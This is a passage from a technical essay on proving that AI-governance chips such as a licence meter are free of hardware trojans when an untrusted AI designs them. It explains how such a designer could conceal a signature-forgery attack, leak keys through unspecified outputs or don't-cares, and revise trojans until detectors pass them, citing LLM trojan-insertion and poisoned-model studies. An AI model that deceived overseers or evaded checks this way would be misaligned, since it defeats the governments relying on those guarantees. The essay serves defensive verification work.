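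### Assumptions about cryptography

A licence limits an accelerator only if nobody can forge one, and no one has proved that any practical signature scheme is unforgeable. Such a proof would also show that P differs from NP, which was still unproven in early December 2026. The specification therefore has to assume that forgery doesn't happen, and that assumption can itself be worded incorrectly.

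An axiom stating that every signature that passes the test appears in the authority's records would be false, because a passing signature exists for every possible licence, whether or not anyone computes it. Security depends on the enormous effort needed to find one. The designer could prove that an unrecorded signature exists without finding it, and then use the contradiction with the axiom to prove anything at all. It is safer to require that the accelerator stay within its limit in any period when every valid licence it receives is in the authority's records. This condition concerns only the inputs that actually arrive, and some sequences of inputs satisfy it while others don't, so it causes no contradiction.

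The theorem is sound if it is worded correctly, but it doesn't protect against someone who can forge signatures, and an AI designer may be the first to know how to forge them. For example, the main American standards meant to withstand quantum computers rely on certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points), and nobody has proved that these problems are hard.

An untrusted designer that found a practical attack on a scheme could keep the attack secret and recommend the scheme anyway. Its proof about the chip would still be correct, so the kernel would accept it.

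Governments should therefore choose the signature scheme themselves, before the designer starts. They could require each licence to carry two signatures from schemes based on unrelated mathematics, such as one based on lattices and one built only from hash functions. A forger would then have to break both. The chip also needs a way to switch to a new scheme when an old one is broken. The specification should cover this update process too, because whoever controls it can redefine what a valid licence is.

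### How much of the world a specification can describe

Some critics doubt that formal specifications can capture the dangers people worry about. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) argues against Tegmark and Omohundro's programme and similar proposals because proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the physical world. His main example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a verification tool on its landing software, but the result covered only faults in the program itself. Around half of all Mars missions had failed, and by one estimate software accounted for about a fifth of the risk, so even perfect software would have left most of the risk in place.

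Dickson adds that the most serious threats are too complex to model. Proving that a DNA sequence is harmless would require simulating its effects on a human body over years, and in 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes of one very simple cell's life. He argues that nobody could collect the data to start a larger simulation, and that AI will not help much with the modelling until it is already superintelligent. Finally, a person who receives a proof about a machine has no simple way to know that the proof describes the machine in front of them. He concludes that such guarantees would need intensive and continuous physical inspection.

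Omohundro replied that he agreed with most of the specific points but not with the conclusion. His main answer is that nobody needs to verify arbitrary systems, because people can design systems that are easy to verify. He also thinks the known laws of physics are good enough, because they predict the outcome of every experiment at everyday energies and an adversary would find it extremely hard to push a device outside that range. A proof about a physical system also doesn't require a full simulation. For example, someone can use the conservation of energy to work out the farthest a weight on a spring can ever swing, without computing its path. Omohundro said that he aimed to protect infrastructure such as software, cryptography and the hardware that AI runs on. Another defender pointed out that the original proposal for DNA machines was only that they refuse certain known pathogens.

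One participant in the discussion, who favours proofs about software, said it is feasible to prove that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions, but hopeless to prove that it will never set off an unknown bug in some other computer on the internet. The second proof would need a specification describing every way anything else could go wrong.

The licence meter is one of the feasible cases, because its rule concerns a counter and a signal and can be stated without modelling a human body. Some of Dickson's doubts about AI have held up better than others. He accepted that AI would help with proofs, and by 2026 it was proving small circuits correct in minutes, but there is far less evidence that it can supply trustworthy models of the physical world. His point about the machine in front of the user still fully applies.

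His objection about complexity also applies when governments decide what the rule should be. They may want to stop anyone from training an AI that can help to build weapons, but a chip cannot detect this. It can count operations, so the negotiators have to limit the number of operations instead. A developer who learns to train a dangerous model with fewer operations stays within the limit, and the proof is still correct.

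## Trojans in circuitry that no property mentions

Even a correct specification of the agreed rule covers only part of what a chip does. A property limits only the signals it names, at the moments it specifies, and the designer is free to do anything with the rest. A chip can therefore have a valid proof of the right property and still contain a trojan.

### Two trojans in the licence meter

The licence meter's property P lets the accelerator run only when the counter is above zero, and property S allows at most 1,000 ticks per licence. A Trojan that refills the counter on a secret input value violates S, so a proof of S rules it out. But the Trojan doesn't violate P, because the counter is above zero after the refill. If people had asked only for a proof of P, the kernel would have accepted the chip with the Trojan in it.

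A different trojan uses the status byte. Suppose the chip also holds a secret key for signing its reports, as the guarantee processor in flexHEG does. While the accelerator is off, the status byte carries no useful information, so the designer uses it to send out the key at eight bits per tick, which takes 32 ticks for a 256-bit key. Anyone who reads the key can forge the chip's reports from then on, for example to certify that a training run stayed within the limit when it didn't. This chip satisfies both P and S, since neither mentions the status byte.

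People could stop this leak by adding a property about the status byte. But a real chip has many outputs, and the designer can use any that people forgot to cover.

### Why testing misses a trigger

Most published trojans have a trigger that activates a payload, the circuitry that does the harm. *TrojanWhisper* (2024) gives a simple example, a serial port that waits for one particular byte and then inverts all the data it receives until someone resets it. Random tests would find this trigger after 256 bytes on average.

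Each extra bit in the trigger doubles the number of tests needed to find it. A 64-bit value has 2^64 possibilities, or about 1.8 × 10^19. At a billion random tests a second, it would take about 585 years on average to hit the right one. If the trigger were two such values in a row, it would take 2^64 times as long.

A high coverage figure, such as the 95% reported for the Redwood accelerator, doesn't change this. The line of RTL that compares the input with the secret value runs on every tick, so it can count as covered even if the comparison has never succeeded.

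A proof of S has to cover every branch of the transition function, however rarely the chip takes it. A rare trigger therefore hides a trojan from tests but not from a proof of a property that the trojan violates. A hostile designer who must supply proofs has good reason to choose a payload like the status byte, which violates none of the properties to be proved.

The payload can also be small. King, Tucek and colleagues (2008), in *Designing and implementing malicious hardware*, built malicious processors that can each support many attacks. One version has a hidden mode that runs an attacker's software underneath the operating system, and the team used it to log in with complete control of the machine. It needed 1,341 extra gates in a processor of about 1.8 million, or less than 0.1%. Another version, which gives ordinary programs access to protected memory, needed 959. An inspector checking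 for an oversized chip would not notice either addition.

### Values that nobody specified

Fern (2016), in *Verification Techniques for Hardware Security*, built trojans that never violate a design's specification, continuing research begun with Kwang-Ting Cheng in 2015. Some of them exploit don't-cares, which chip designers use routinely. When a signal's value doesn't matter in some situation, the designer can mark it as a don't-care by writing X in the Verilog instead of 0 or 1, and the design tools pick whichever value makes the circuit smaller.

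In one small example, a circuit transforms a number in one of three ways, selected by a two-bit control signal. Two bits can take four values, so one is unused, and the designer writes X for the output in that case, meaning that any output is allowed. A trojan can output a secret key there. Fern compared the clean design with the trojaned one using a commercial equivalence checker, a tool that confirms whether two versions of a circuit behave alike. It found no difference, whether the trojan was in the RTL or in the netlist. The tool was working correctly, because the clean design allows any output in the fourth case, including the key.

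The same thing is possible in a real cryptographic circuit. Fern examined a processor that multiplies a point on an elliptic curve by a secret number, a basic operation in many signature schemes. The calculation goes through many states, and users care only about the final result. In one intermediate state, don't-cares leave part of the output undefined. A trojan there can leak every bit of the key to someone who sees only the processor's normal outputs, while leaving the final result correct.

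A tool can find such openings systematically. For each don't-care bit, it makes one copy of the circuit with the bit at 0 and another with it at 1, then checks whether any input can make the visible outputs differ. If none can, the bit is harmless. In the elliptic-curve processor, this test showed that 231 of the 538 don't-care bits were harmless, and further analysis found that 35 of the other 307 were definitely dangerous. Giving those 35 a fixed value made the module that contains them 0.04% larger, whereas fixing every don't-care bit in the module made it 8% larger. For a governance chip, fixing them all seems worth the extra 8%, because nobody then has to decide which bits are safe.

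But fixing every X would not be enough, because much unspecified behaviour never appears as an X. For example, a bus, the shared wires that connect the parts of a chip, has rules for what its data wires carry during a transfer. Between transfers, no part of the chip reads these wires, so their values usually don't matter.

Fern looked for such gaps in a serial-port controller by planting 1,183 small artificial faults, one at a time, and running a commercial suite of 80 tests on each faulty version. The tests missed 110 of the faults, and 30 of those changed something that an outsider could observe. The three ranked most dangerous all affected the bus's data wires while the controller was not answering a read request. A trojan built on this gap could leak 32 bits every time the processor wrote to the controller. Writes happen constantly, so this trojan has no rare trigger to look for. After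 Fern added a rule that the data wires may change only after a reset or in answer to a read, the tests caught the trojan.

A later trojan used AXI4-Lite, a widely used bus standard from the chip company Arm, to let two devices read data that the bus normally hides from them. More than 50 automatic checks of the bus rules ran during the simulation and found no violations. The trojan added at most 3% to the design's registers and logic and didn't slow it down. In a complete system running Linux, a similar trojan let an ordinary user read the administrator's memory transfers. A guarantee processor would also exchange data with the hardware's owner over a bus.

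### States that the chip never reaches

A designer has some freedom even when every output of a circuit has a specified value. *Design for Assurance* (2023) distinguishes the don't-cares that Fern used from internal ones, which are combinations of signals that never occur in normal operation. For example, the logic may guarantee that two particular wires are never both 1. In *Why You Should Care About Don't Cares* (2017), Hu, Zhang and colleagues hid trojans behind such combinations and found that these trojans can pass formal equivalence checking.

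The licence meter has internal don't-cares too. Its 10-bit counter can hold any number up to 1,023, but the chip never sets it above 1,000. A trojan that reacts only to values from 1,001 to 1,023 changes nothing in any reachable state, so the proof of S would still succeed. Someone would have to trigger it by forcing the counter into that range from outside, for instance by disturbing the chip's power supply at the right moment. The owner of a data centre could attempt this if the tamper-proof enclosure failed.

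Dai and Yavuz (2021), in *A Symbolic Approach to Detecting Hardware Trojans Triggered by Don't Care Transitions*, developed a method for detecting some trojans of this family. Many circuits contain a state machine, which moves between a fixed set of states, and the designer often doesn't define what happens in the unused ones. The method finds these undefined transitions and the trojans that use them, and it raised no false alarms in their tests. It has to examine the netlist to be sure of finding them all, because the design tools decide what the circuit does in states the RTL leaves undefined.

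A government could also ask for a stronger theorem, that the meter stays within its limit from every state its registers can hold, including states it can never reach. That would catch circuitry that reacts to a counter at 1,010. But it would also reject many designs that contain no Trojan, and it would not catch a Trojan whose payload is a leak that no property mentions.

### Detectors that look for suspicious structure

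Some researchers have tried to find trojans without knowing what they do, by looking for circuitry that is almost always idle. *Overcoming an Untrusted Computing Base* (Hicks, Finnicum and colleagues, 2010) introduced a detector called unused circuit identification (UCI), which records the values on a design's wires while the tests run. If two connected wires have the same value throughout, the circuitry between them has had no effect, and UCI flags it as possibly malicious. The team's BlueChip system then removes the flagged circuitry and uses software to do the same job if the chip ever needs it.

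A year later, in *Defeating UCI*, Sturton, Hicks and colleagues (2011) built malicious circuits that pass the tests and that UCI doesn't flag. UCI compares wires in pairs, so a designer can evade it by making each pair disagree at some point during testing, which can happen without the circuit as a whole misbehaving. Sturton says the team defined one class of malicious circuits and found suitable ones by trying every member up to a certain size. Hicks and King worked on both UCI and the attack on it.

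Zhang and Xu (2013) concluded that a stealthy trojan must both be hard to trigger and evade checks for unused circuitry. Two detectors introduced that year measured other things.

FANCI estimates, without relying on tests, how often changing a single wire that feeds a piece of logic would change the output. In a circuit that compares 64 bits with a secret value, one wire matters only if the other 63 already match, which is true in one case out of 2^63. Few wires in ordinary logic have so little influence. VeriTrust uses the tests to look for inputs that made no difference to a signal in any combination the tests exercised, such as an input that serves only a trigger.

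Some detectors of this generation flagged every trojan in Trust-Hub, the standard public collection. Zhang, Yuan and Xu, who had also worked on VeriTrust, then showed in *DeTrust* (2014) how to evade both VeriTrust and FANCI. Their trojans recognise the secret value in small pieces spread over many clock ticks, so no wire has an unusually small influence on the logic it feeds. The trigger also shares its inputs with ordinary functions, so each input makes a difference in some test.

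In both rounds, people who had built a detector also found the way around it, because they knew exactly what it measured. An untrusted AI designer would be in the same position if the detectors were public. Trojans are usually idle and weak in influence, but they don't have to be, because the same function can be built out of gates in countless ways. The designer can run the detector in private and rearrange the circuit until it passes, while keeping the trojan. The bus trojans don't even need rearranging, since their circuitry is active all the time. Rearranging gates doesn't help against a proof of S, because the proof concerns what the chip does, however its gates are arranged.

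### Language models that write trojans

Inserting a trojan into RTL used to require an expert. In *CITADEL*, Thangellamudi, Saravanan and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5 insert trojans into five designs, including an encryption circuit and a small processor. People chose a type of weakness and a signal to attack, and GPT-5 wrote the trigger and the payload. All 15 trojans compiled, survived the translation into gates, and worked when the team set them off. None showed up in as many as 100,000 random tests.

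That is a small number of tests. The trigger in one of the encryption trojans depends mainly on 16 bits of data and key, so a few million random encryptions would very probably have set it off. But a longer trigger needs only a few more gates, and a designer that expected serious testing would use one.

A model can also learn from a detector's alarms. In *TrojanGYM*, Sreekumar, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked four models each to insert four kinds of trojan into four designs, giving 64 cases. A graph neural network trained to recognise trojans from the way data flows through a circuit checked each result. If it raised an alarm, the model received the detector's scores and could try again, for up to four attempts. On average, 12.5% of cases evaded the detector at the first attempt and 36% by the fourth. For the strongest model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, the figure rose from 12.5% to 68.75%.

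The paper reports a detection rate of 64% by counting every case that didn't evade the detector. This overstates the detector's success, because in about 40% of cases the models failed to produce a design that compiled and passed its ordinary tests. The detector caught only about a quarter of cases. Of Claude Opus 4.5's 16 cases, 11 evaded the detector, 4 didn't work, and 1 was caught. The detector had caught 10 at the first attempt, so it lost most of its effectiveness once the model saw its scores. Opus 4.8, the best prover in the CircuitProver tests, is a later version of the same model.

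Sreekumar and colleagues left out GPT-5 because they expected it to refuse to write trojans, but GPT-5 wrote all the trojans in *CITADEL*. A model's refusals therefore offer little protection, and they would offer none against a designer that wants to plant a trojan.

The AI designer may also serve an attacker without showing any sign of it in its usual behaviour. *RTLGuard* (Rezakhani, Azar and Kamali, 2026) considers models that an attacker has poisoned by slipping examples into their training data. Such a model writes normal RTL until a request contains a certain cue, which can be an innocent-looking phrase, and then it writes a trojan. People who test the model without the cue see nothing wrong, much as they miss a trojan in a circuit when their tests don't trigger it. The malicious code is also plausible enough to get past reviewers and simulations.

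To defend against this attack, Rezakhani and colleagues propose retraining the suspect model to imitate, on clean examples, a small model trained on trusted RTL. This doesn't require knowing the cue. They report that the attack then succeeds much less often and that the retrained model still writes correct code. However, the defence requires access to the suspect model's parameters, which AI companies rarely release for their best models. The researchers also tested it on fairly small models, so it is uncertain how well it would work on one that can design a whole chip.

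### How far to trust a detection rate

Several AI-based detectors have high scores. *TrojanLoC* (Xiao, Wang et al., 2025) used a language model to turn RTL into lists of numbers and trained a classifier on them. The classifier reached an F1 score of 0.99, where 1 means it found every trojan and raised no false alarms. But about 80% of the designs in the dataset contained a trojan, so a program that flagged every design would score about 0.89. GPT-4.1 wrote the trojans for both training and testing, so the result mainly shows that the classifier can recognise trojans written by that model.

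Older methods look worse when their false alarms are counted. *Explainability Methods for Hardware Trojan Detection* (2026) revisits a well-known detector that found 82.6% of the trojan gates in Trust-Hub circuits. It also flagged about half of the trojan-free gates, so an expert checking every alarm would have to examine about half the chip by hand. Roughly 95% of the alarms were false.

Detectors also do worse on unfamiliar designs, and the first governance chip would belong to a new family of circuits. *Protocol effects on feature-based hardware-Trojan detection across Trust-Hub families* (2026) tested two common methods on 16 netlists, and both did worse on a family that was not in their training data. Even detectors trained for the purpose can miss many trojans written by language models. The improved detector by Sreekumar and colleagues found 7 of 14 trojans from an earlier study, in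 which the original detector had found none.

General-purpose language models can also look for flaws directly. According to *AttackonCTF* (2026), they found 75–83% of the flaws planted in designs for a hardware security competition, but mostly by comparing each design with its published original. When the researchers rewrote the designs so that they worked the same but looked different, accuracy fell to about 15%. A chip that an AI designs from scratch has no clean original to compare against, so the lower figure is probably the better guide to what a reviewer could expect.

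These rates describe trojans that people have collected, but a hostile designer chooses which trojan to submit. Suppose a detector catches 99% of the trojans a designer can produce. If the designer can run the detector in private and its attempts are independent, it needs 100 attempts on average to find a trojan that passes, and the governments see only that one. With feedback from the detector, as in *TrojanGYM*, it needs fewer attempts.

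Keeping the detector secret, like the kernels, would leave the designer only one attempt, but a rate of 99% would still apply only to trojans like those in the test set. A designer more capable than the people and models that built the detector may invent a kind of trojan that no published rate covers. The results for Claude Opus 4.5 are from a single experiment, but they suggest that the gap grows with the designer's ability.

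The detector might itself be compromised. In *Design of AI Trojans for Evading Machine Learning-based Detection of Hardware Trojans*, Pan and Mishra (2022) implanted a backdoor that an attacker can trigger to make a machine-learning detector overlook a hardware trojan. As with the kernel, the detector and its training data should come from someone with no connection to the designer.

Detectors are still worth running because an alarm can be strong evidence of a trojan, even though the absence of an alarm is weak evidence that there is none. When a detector flags a piece of circuitry, experts can examine it and ask the designer for a proof that it does nothing harmful. This may well catch a designer that is careless or weaker than the detector. But none of these methods can show that a chip contains no trojan, and none can find one that somebody adds in the factory.

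*An Automated Pre-silicon IP Trustworthiness Assessment for Hardware Assurance*, by Hallman, Landoll and colleagues, describes comparing a circuit block's RTL with a model of what the block should do, which doesn't depend on recognising trojans. If the model is independent, trusted and complete, people can use commercial tools to prove that the RTL does what the model does and nothing else. The key in the status byte would show up as a difference from the model. But such models generally don't exist outside certain critical blocks.

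## Specifications that leave no behaviour free

The status byte could carry the key out of the chip because no property restricted that byte. The direct fix is to specify the value of every output at every clock tick. Any extra behaviour that reaches an output then contradicts the specification, so the designer can't finish the proof, even if nobody suspected that output.

### A reference machine for the licence meter

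People can write such a specification as a second machine, much simpler than the chip, that computes the required outputs. For the licence meter, this reference machine needs only one number, *n*, which starts at 0.

| In this tick | Accelerator | Status byte | Next *n* |
|---|---|---|---|
| A valid licence arrives | off | 0 | 1,000 |
| No licence, *n* above zero | on | 1 | *n* − 1 |
| No licence, *n* at zero | off | 0 | 0 |

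To prove that a circuit matches this table, the designer supplies a relation *R* that pairs states of the circuit with states of the reference machine. The kernel checks two facts about it:

1. *R* pairs the two starting states.
2. Whenever *R* pairs two states, every input makes both machines produce the same outputs and move to states that *R* also pairs.

By induction, the outputs agree at every tick for every sequence of inputs. This is a refinement proof, which shows that the circuit does only what the specification allows. Here the specification allows exactly one behaviour for each sequence of inputs. For an honest meter, *R* can be "the counter equals *n*". Nobody has to trust the designer's choice of *R*, because a bad choice can only make the proof fail.

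Both example trojans violate the specification. If a secret input refills the circuit's counter, it holds 1,000 while *n* is still 0, and on the next tick the circuit turns the accelerator on while the reference machine keeps it off. If the circuit sends out the key, the status byte holds eight bits of the key on a tick when the table requires 0.

Refinement allows extra circuitry that never changes an output, so a circuit with thousands of spare registers can still refine the reference machine.

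### Testing whether a list of properties is complete

Engineers in industry more often write a list of properties, each describing one operation, than a full reference machine. Some commercial verification tools can test whether such a list is complete, in the sense that it determines all the outputs. The test is:

For any two runs that satisfy every property and have the same inputs, the outputs are the same at every tick.

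The test uses only the list, not the chip. Properties P and S fail it because two runs can both keep the accelerator off while the status byte is 0 in one and 7 in the other. The tool displays such a pair, so the engineer can see which output is free. The enabling signal isn't determined either, because S sets only a maximum.

A contradictory list of properties passes the test trivially, because no run satisfies it. A proof that a real circuit has all the properties rules out a contradiction, as long as the assumptions about the inputs can be met.

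Engineers usually grant exemptions. They might require a bus's data wires to be determined only while another wire marks the data as valid. Such exemptions are sensible when the aim is to catch mistakes, but Fern's bus trojans used the behaviour that this one leaves undetermined. For a governance chip, people would have to run the test without exemptions.

### The refinement paradox

Requiring a set value on every idle wire can make the circuit larger, and requiring each answer at an exact tick means the specification must describe the chip's internal timing. Specification writers therefore like to leave some outputs open, which gives a hostile designer the same opportunity as a don't-care.

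*Verifying Probabilistic Correctness in Isabelle with pGCL* (2012) gives an example. A specification stores a secret bit *h* and then sets a public bit *l* to 0 or 1, without specifying which. A program that copies *h* into *l* is a valid refinement, because *l* always ends up as 0 or 1. Similarly, if the reference machine allowed any status byte while the accelerator is off, the circuit that sends out the key would refine it.

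*Whither Programs as Specifications* (2019) shows the effect by listing the eight possible runs of an example program. Whatever the public bit is at the end, the secret bit could have been either value, so an observer learns nothing about it. Refinement lets a developer delete runs, and deleting four of the eight leaves a program that copies the secret bit into the public bit.

According to *Formal approaches to information hiding* (2011), Jacob pointed out in 1989 that a correct refinement of a secure specification can be insecure, which researchers later named the refinement paradox. In *A Few Remarks About Formal Development of Secure Systems* (2009), Jaeger and Hardin discuss a malicious developer, much like the untrusted designer, who exploits any weakness in a specification while delivering a mechanically checked proof of compliance. They also note that refinement usually treats a program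 as a black box with inputs and outputs, so it ignores how long the program takes to run.

One fix is to replace the free choice with a random one. If the specification requires *l* to be the result of a fair coin toss, a program that copies *h* no longer refines it. This suits random outputs, but most idle wires aren't random.

### Noninterference

A more general repair is to require noninterference, which means that a secret has no effect on what an outsider can observe. Let out(*k*, *p*, *t*) be the values of all observable outputs at tick *t* when the chip starts with secret *k* and receives the sequence of public inputs *p*. The requirement is:

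For all secrets *k* and *k*′, every input sequence *p* and every tick *t*, out(*k*, *p*, *t*) = out(*k*′, *p*, *t*).

The formula compares two runs, and no condition on single runs can replace it. A harmless chip with arbitrary values on its idle status byte might output the bytes of the key once by coincidence, and that run would look just like a run of the trojan. Only a pair of runs with the same inputs, different keys and different status bytes reveals the trojan.

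With this requirement added, the specification can leave the idle status byte open. The designer may put 0 or the counter's value there, but not the key. The requirement should apply to the finished circuit, since a loose specification can appear secure and still have refinements that leak. *Generalized Security-Preserving Refinement for Concurrent Systems* (2025) offers another approach, using two conditions that together imply noninterference. Roughly, states that look alike to an outsider must still look alike after the same step, and steps hidden from the outsider must change nothing visible. A refinement is acceptable only if it preserves both conditions in the implementation.

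Noninterference doesn't replace S. The refill trojan uses no secret data, so it satisfies noninterference. Noninterference also protects only the data that someone has declared secret, which for a governance chip would have to include the owner's data as well as the signing key.

### Following secrets through the gates

One way to check for leaks is to label every bit with whether a secret could have influenced it. Tiwari and colleagues did this for individual logic gates, a method called gate-level information-flow tracking. Extra circuitry computes the labels alongside the data, using the inputs' values as well as their labels. For example, if one input to an AND gate is a public 0, the output is 0 whatever the other input holds, so the output stays public even when that other input is secret.

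*Information Flow Coverage Metrics for Hardware Security Verification* (2023) distinguishes explicit flows, in which a circuit copies data, from implicit ones, in which data affects whether something else happens. For example, if a circuit waits an extra clock cycle when a key bit is 1, an outsider can learn the bit by timing the circuit, even though the circuit never copies it.

*LLM-IFT* (2025) reviews where researchers have applied the gate-level method. One team combined it with proofs in Coq to check for trojans in the OpenRISC processor and in circuits for RSA encryption. Another added a model checker, which produces a counterexample when a secret can leak. Tracking every bit takes too many resources on large chips, so newer tools attach labels to bigger building blocks or to the RTL, but even these add a lot of circuitry. *LLM-IFT* itself uses a language model to do the tracking, which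 may help people find leaks but doesn't prove that there are none.

### Two copies that differ only in the secret

*Processor Hardware Security Vulnerabilities and their Detection by Unique Program Execution Checking* (Fadiheh, Stoffel and colleagues, 2018) checks a version of noninterference without labels. A solver receives two copies of a processor that differ only in protected data in memory. It searches for a program without access rights to that data whose results or timing would differ between the copies. The solver may start from any state, so it doesn't have to find the long sequence of inputs that leads there. Some of these starting states can never occur, and people have to rule out the false alarms they cause.

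The team tested RocketChip, an open-source processor with about 250,000 lines of RTL. When the secret was only in main memory, the solver took 35 minutes to prove that the secret reached no part of the processor's logic. When the cache also held a copy, the secret influenced 23 internal registers, and proving that none of this could reach a program took about ten person-days. The check also found a mistake in the processor's memory protection.

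The team then changed 17 lines, which made the processor faster without adding registers. The modified processor passed every functional test, but it let a program work out protected data from how long its own instructions took. The solver found an early sign of the leak in one minute and the complete leak in three. An untrusted designer could plant the same flaw and truthfully describe it as an optimisation, so this experiment is strong evidence for demanding a proof about timing.

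In *A Scalable Formal Verification Methodology for Data-Oblivious Hardware*, Deutschmann, Müller and colleagues (2023) used two copies of a chip's design to test whether the data the chip processes affects its timing.

| Design | Bits of state | Does data affect timing? |
|---|---|---|
| SHA-512 hashing circuit | 2,162 | No |
| BasicRSA encryption circuit | 532 | Yes, including the secret key |
| Ibex processor in its constant-time mode | 1,021 | Yes, for memory accesses that cross a word boundary |
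| CVA6 processor | 682,849 | Yes, for division, branches and some memory accesses |
| BOOM processor | over 500,000 | No for most integer arithmetic, yes for division and branches |

The Ibex result was surprising because the processor's makers had verified it extensively and built the mode to prevent such leaks. For BOOM, some early proofs ran for over 20 hours. The team then found a proof by induction over a single clock tick, which the solver finished in five seconds. The proof had to leave out the insides of some large parts, such as the caches, and check only the signals going into them.

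Two copies can also reveal trojans directly. Duque Antón, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *A Golden-Free Formal Method for Trojan Detection in Non-Interfering Accelerators*, give both copies the same inputs from some moment on but let their earlier inputs differ. If a sequence of inputs triggers a trojan, one copy can have received the sequence and the other not, so their behaviour diverges. The method requires no specification, and it found every trojan with such a trigger in the Trust-Hub collection's accelerators. But it works only for circuits whose outputs don't depend on earlier inputs. That includes a hashing circuit inside a governance chip but not the licence meter, which must keep track of how much of a licence is left.

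### Knox: showing that the wires reveal nothing extra

Noninterference is too strict for a chip that signs reports, because a signature depends on the key. People want to allow the signature and forbid any other output that depends on the key. In *Verifying Hardware Security Modules with Information-Preserving Refinement*, Athalye, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2022) give a definition that does this and present Knox, a tool for proving that a chip meets it. They applied Knox to hardware security modules, small chips that keep a secret and perform a few operations with it.

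The specification of such a chip is a short program. One of the chips stores a secret behind a PIN. Its specification has one operation to store the secret and another to retrieve it, which refuses after ten wrong guesses. The specification doesn't mention wires or clock ticks. A second program, the driver, describes how an honest computer performs each operation by setting and reading the chip's wires. People have to audit both programs.

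The definition compares two situations. In the real one, an attacker can set the chip's input wires and read its output wires at every tick. In the ideal one, the attacker interacts with an emulator, a program that has no access to the chip's secrets and can only call the operations in the specification. The chip is secure if some emulator exists that the attacker can't tell apart from the chip. Anyone could then learn whatever the attacker learns from the real wires, including from their timing, by using the specified operations.

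The designer has to supply the emulator. The team's emulators run a copy of the circuit filled with dummy data. When the copy is about to compare a guess with the PIN, the emulator gets the result from the specification and writes it into the copy. From then on, the copy's outputs must match the real chip's at every tick. If the real chip took longer to check a guess whose first digits were right, the copy could not reproduce the delay, because it doesn't contain the PIN.

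This solves the status byte problem without a property specific to that byte. The emulator has to reproduce every output wire, including those nobody thought to specify, and it can't produce the bytes of a key it doesn't have.

The proofs exposed several bugs. In the PIN chip, recording a wrong guess took slightly longer than clearing the count after a right one. An attacker could cut the power between those two moments and guess forever without using up the ten attempts. The program was correct and even recovered properly from power failures, so a proof of ordinary correctness would have missed this bug. The timing of a password-hashing chip revealed whether it had performed an odd or even number of operations. A chip that generates one-time login codes used a division whose duration depended on secret data.

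Two gaps matter more with a hostile designer than they did for the team. One is the amount of computing the emulator may do. Without a limit, a chip that leaks its private key could pass with an emulator that works out the key from the public one by brute force. The team read its own emulators to rule this out. An AI could supply an emulator that is long and confusing to read, so people should limit how much it may compute per tick and have the kernel check a proof that it stays within that limit.

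The other gap is that the definition is mainly about secrets. A trojan that responds to an unusual signal by freezing the chip until the next reset reveals nothing, and an emulator can easily imitate it, but a data centre's owner would regard it as a kill switch. For the wire that enables the accelerator, people would still need a requirement for every tick, like the one in the reference machine.

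Knox also can't handle chips with true random number generators. Zhao (2024) extended the definition to cover them.

### Parfait: the same guarantee for a larger chip

Knox compares the specification with the whole circuit in one step, which was too hard for public-key signatures, and a governance chip needs these signatures for its reports. In *Modular Verification of Secure and Leakage-Free Systems*, Athalye, Corrigan-Gibbs and colleagues (2024) divided the comparison into stages in a system called Parfait. They proved that if a circuit reveals no more than an assembly program, and the program reveals no more than the specification, then the circuit reveals no more than the specification. Parfait has five levels, from the specification through three forms of the software to the circuit.

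The last stage is the hardest because one signature takes tens of millions of clock cycles. Parfait runs the assembly program and the circuit side by side on unknown data and pauses often to have a solver prove that their registers and memory still match. This keeps each proof small, but the signing chip still needs hundreds of millions of solver queries.

| Chip | Specification (lines) | Verilog (lines) | Software (lines) | Proof (lines) | Computing time |
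|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knox, PIN-protected storage | 60 | 2,670 | 190 | 470 | 3.6 hours |
| Knox, password hashing | 150 | 3,020 | 240 | 650 | 1.3 hours |
| Knox, one-time codes | 180 | 2,950 | 360 | 830 | 52 minutes |
| Parfait, password hashing on Ibex | 30 | 13,500 | 1,000 | 510 | 6 minutes |
| Parfait, signatures on Ibex | 40 | 13,500 | 2,300 | 810 | 80 hours |

The drivers add about 100 lines each. Parfait's specifications look shorter partly because they take their cryptographic definitions from an existing library, which an auditor would also have to read. Once the system was in place, adding the password application took a developer two hours, as did moving both applications to a different processor.

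The verified signing chip makes 1.1 signatures a second, while two commercial modules make 12.5 and 13.7. Most of the slowdown comes from the verified compiler, since an ordinary compiler raised the rate to 8.1. The slowdown hardly matters for a governance chip that signs a report every hour.

The trusted base is a more serious weakness. It includes two proof assistants, the solver Z3, two compilers, a program that translates the Verilog, and a pen-and-paper argument that joins the proofs. These tools were reasonable for Athalye and colleagues, who were checking their own work, but a hostile designer could search them for an exploitable bug, and they contain far more code than a small kernel. More recent research has proved a single theorem in Rocq about the tick-by-tick confidentiality of cryptographic software and the hardware under it, which is closer to what a suspicious government would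 want.

### How much people would have to read

A specification that fixes every output at every tick can be as long as the design. To predict exactly when the Ibex-based signing chip will answer, a reference machine would have to reproduce each delay inside the processor, and so would repeat much of the 13,500 lines of Verilog. People would then have to audit something about as large as the chip, which the proof was meant to make unnecessary. People don't reliably audit specifications even in mathematics, as the definitions behind Axiom's theorem showed.

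Knox and Parfait avoid the problem by allowing any timing that does not depend on secrets, so a 40-line specification can cover a large circuit. But the specification is short because signing is simple to describe. A governance chip's rule may be much longer, and no choice of proof method would shorten it. The rule might have to define which instructions count as operations, how to add up the counts from thousands of chips, and who may change the limit.

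A long reference machine does have one advantage over a long list of properties, because people can run it, feeding it licences and watching what it does. Two governments could also write reference machines separately and have a solver compare them. Because each machine determines every output, any disagreement shows up as a specific sequence of inputs on which their outputs differ, and negotiators can discuss that sequence without knowing any logic. The governments must not let the designer write either machine, because it could put the trojan in the reference, and every faithful chip would then have to contain it.

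### Verifying a small core and isolating the rest

Another way to reduce the burden is to leave most of the chip unverified. A small core would hold the signing key and the counter, and it alone would control the accelerator and every wire that leaves the enclosure. The rest of the chip would have no access to secrets. The proof would assume that the rest could send the core any signals at all, so it would hold even if the rest were malicious.

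This works well for the key. An untrusted part can also do work for the core if the core can easily check its answers. Testing a signature in the scheme described earlier requires dividing by *s*, which is slow, but the rest of the chip can supply 1/*s* and the core can confirm it with one multiplication.

This approach works less well for measurement. If an untrusted part counts the operations, the core will sign whatever number it receives, so the core has to do the counting itself and observe the traffic directly. The owner's data is also hard to protect. If an untrusted part reads the data and also produces messages that the core sends on, it can hide data in the wording or timing of those messages. To prevent this, the core would have to restrict the messages to a fixed format and schedule.

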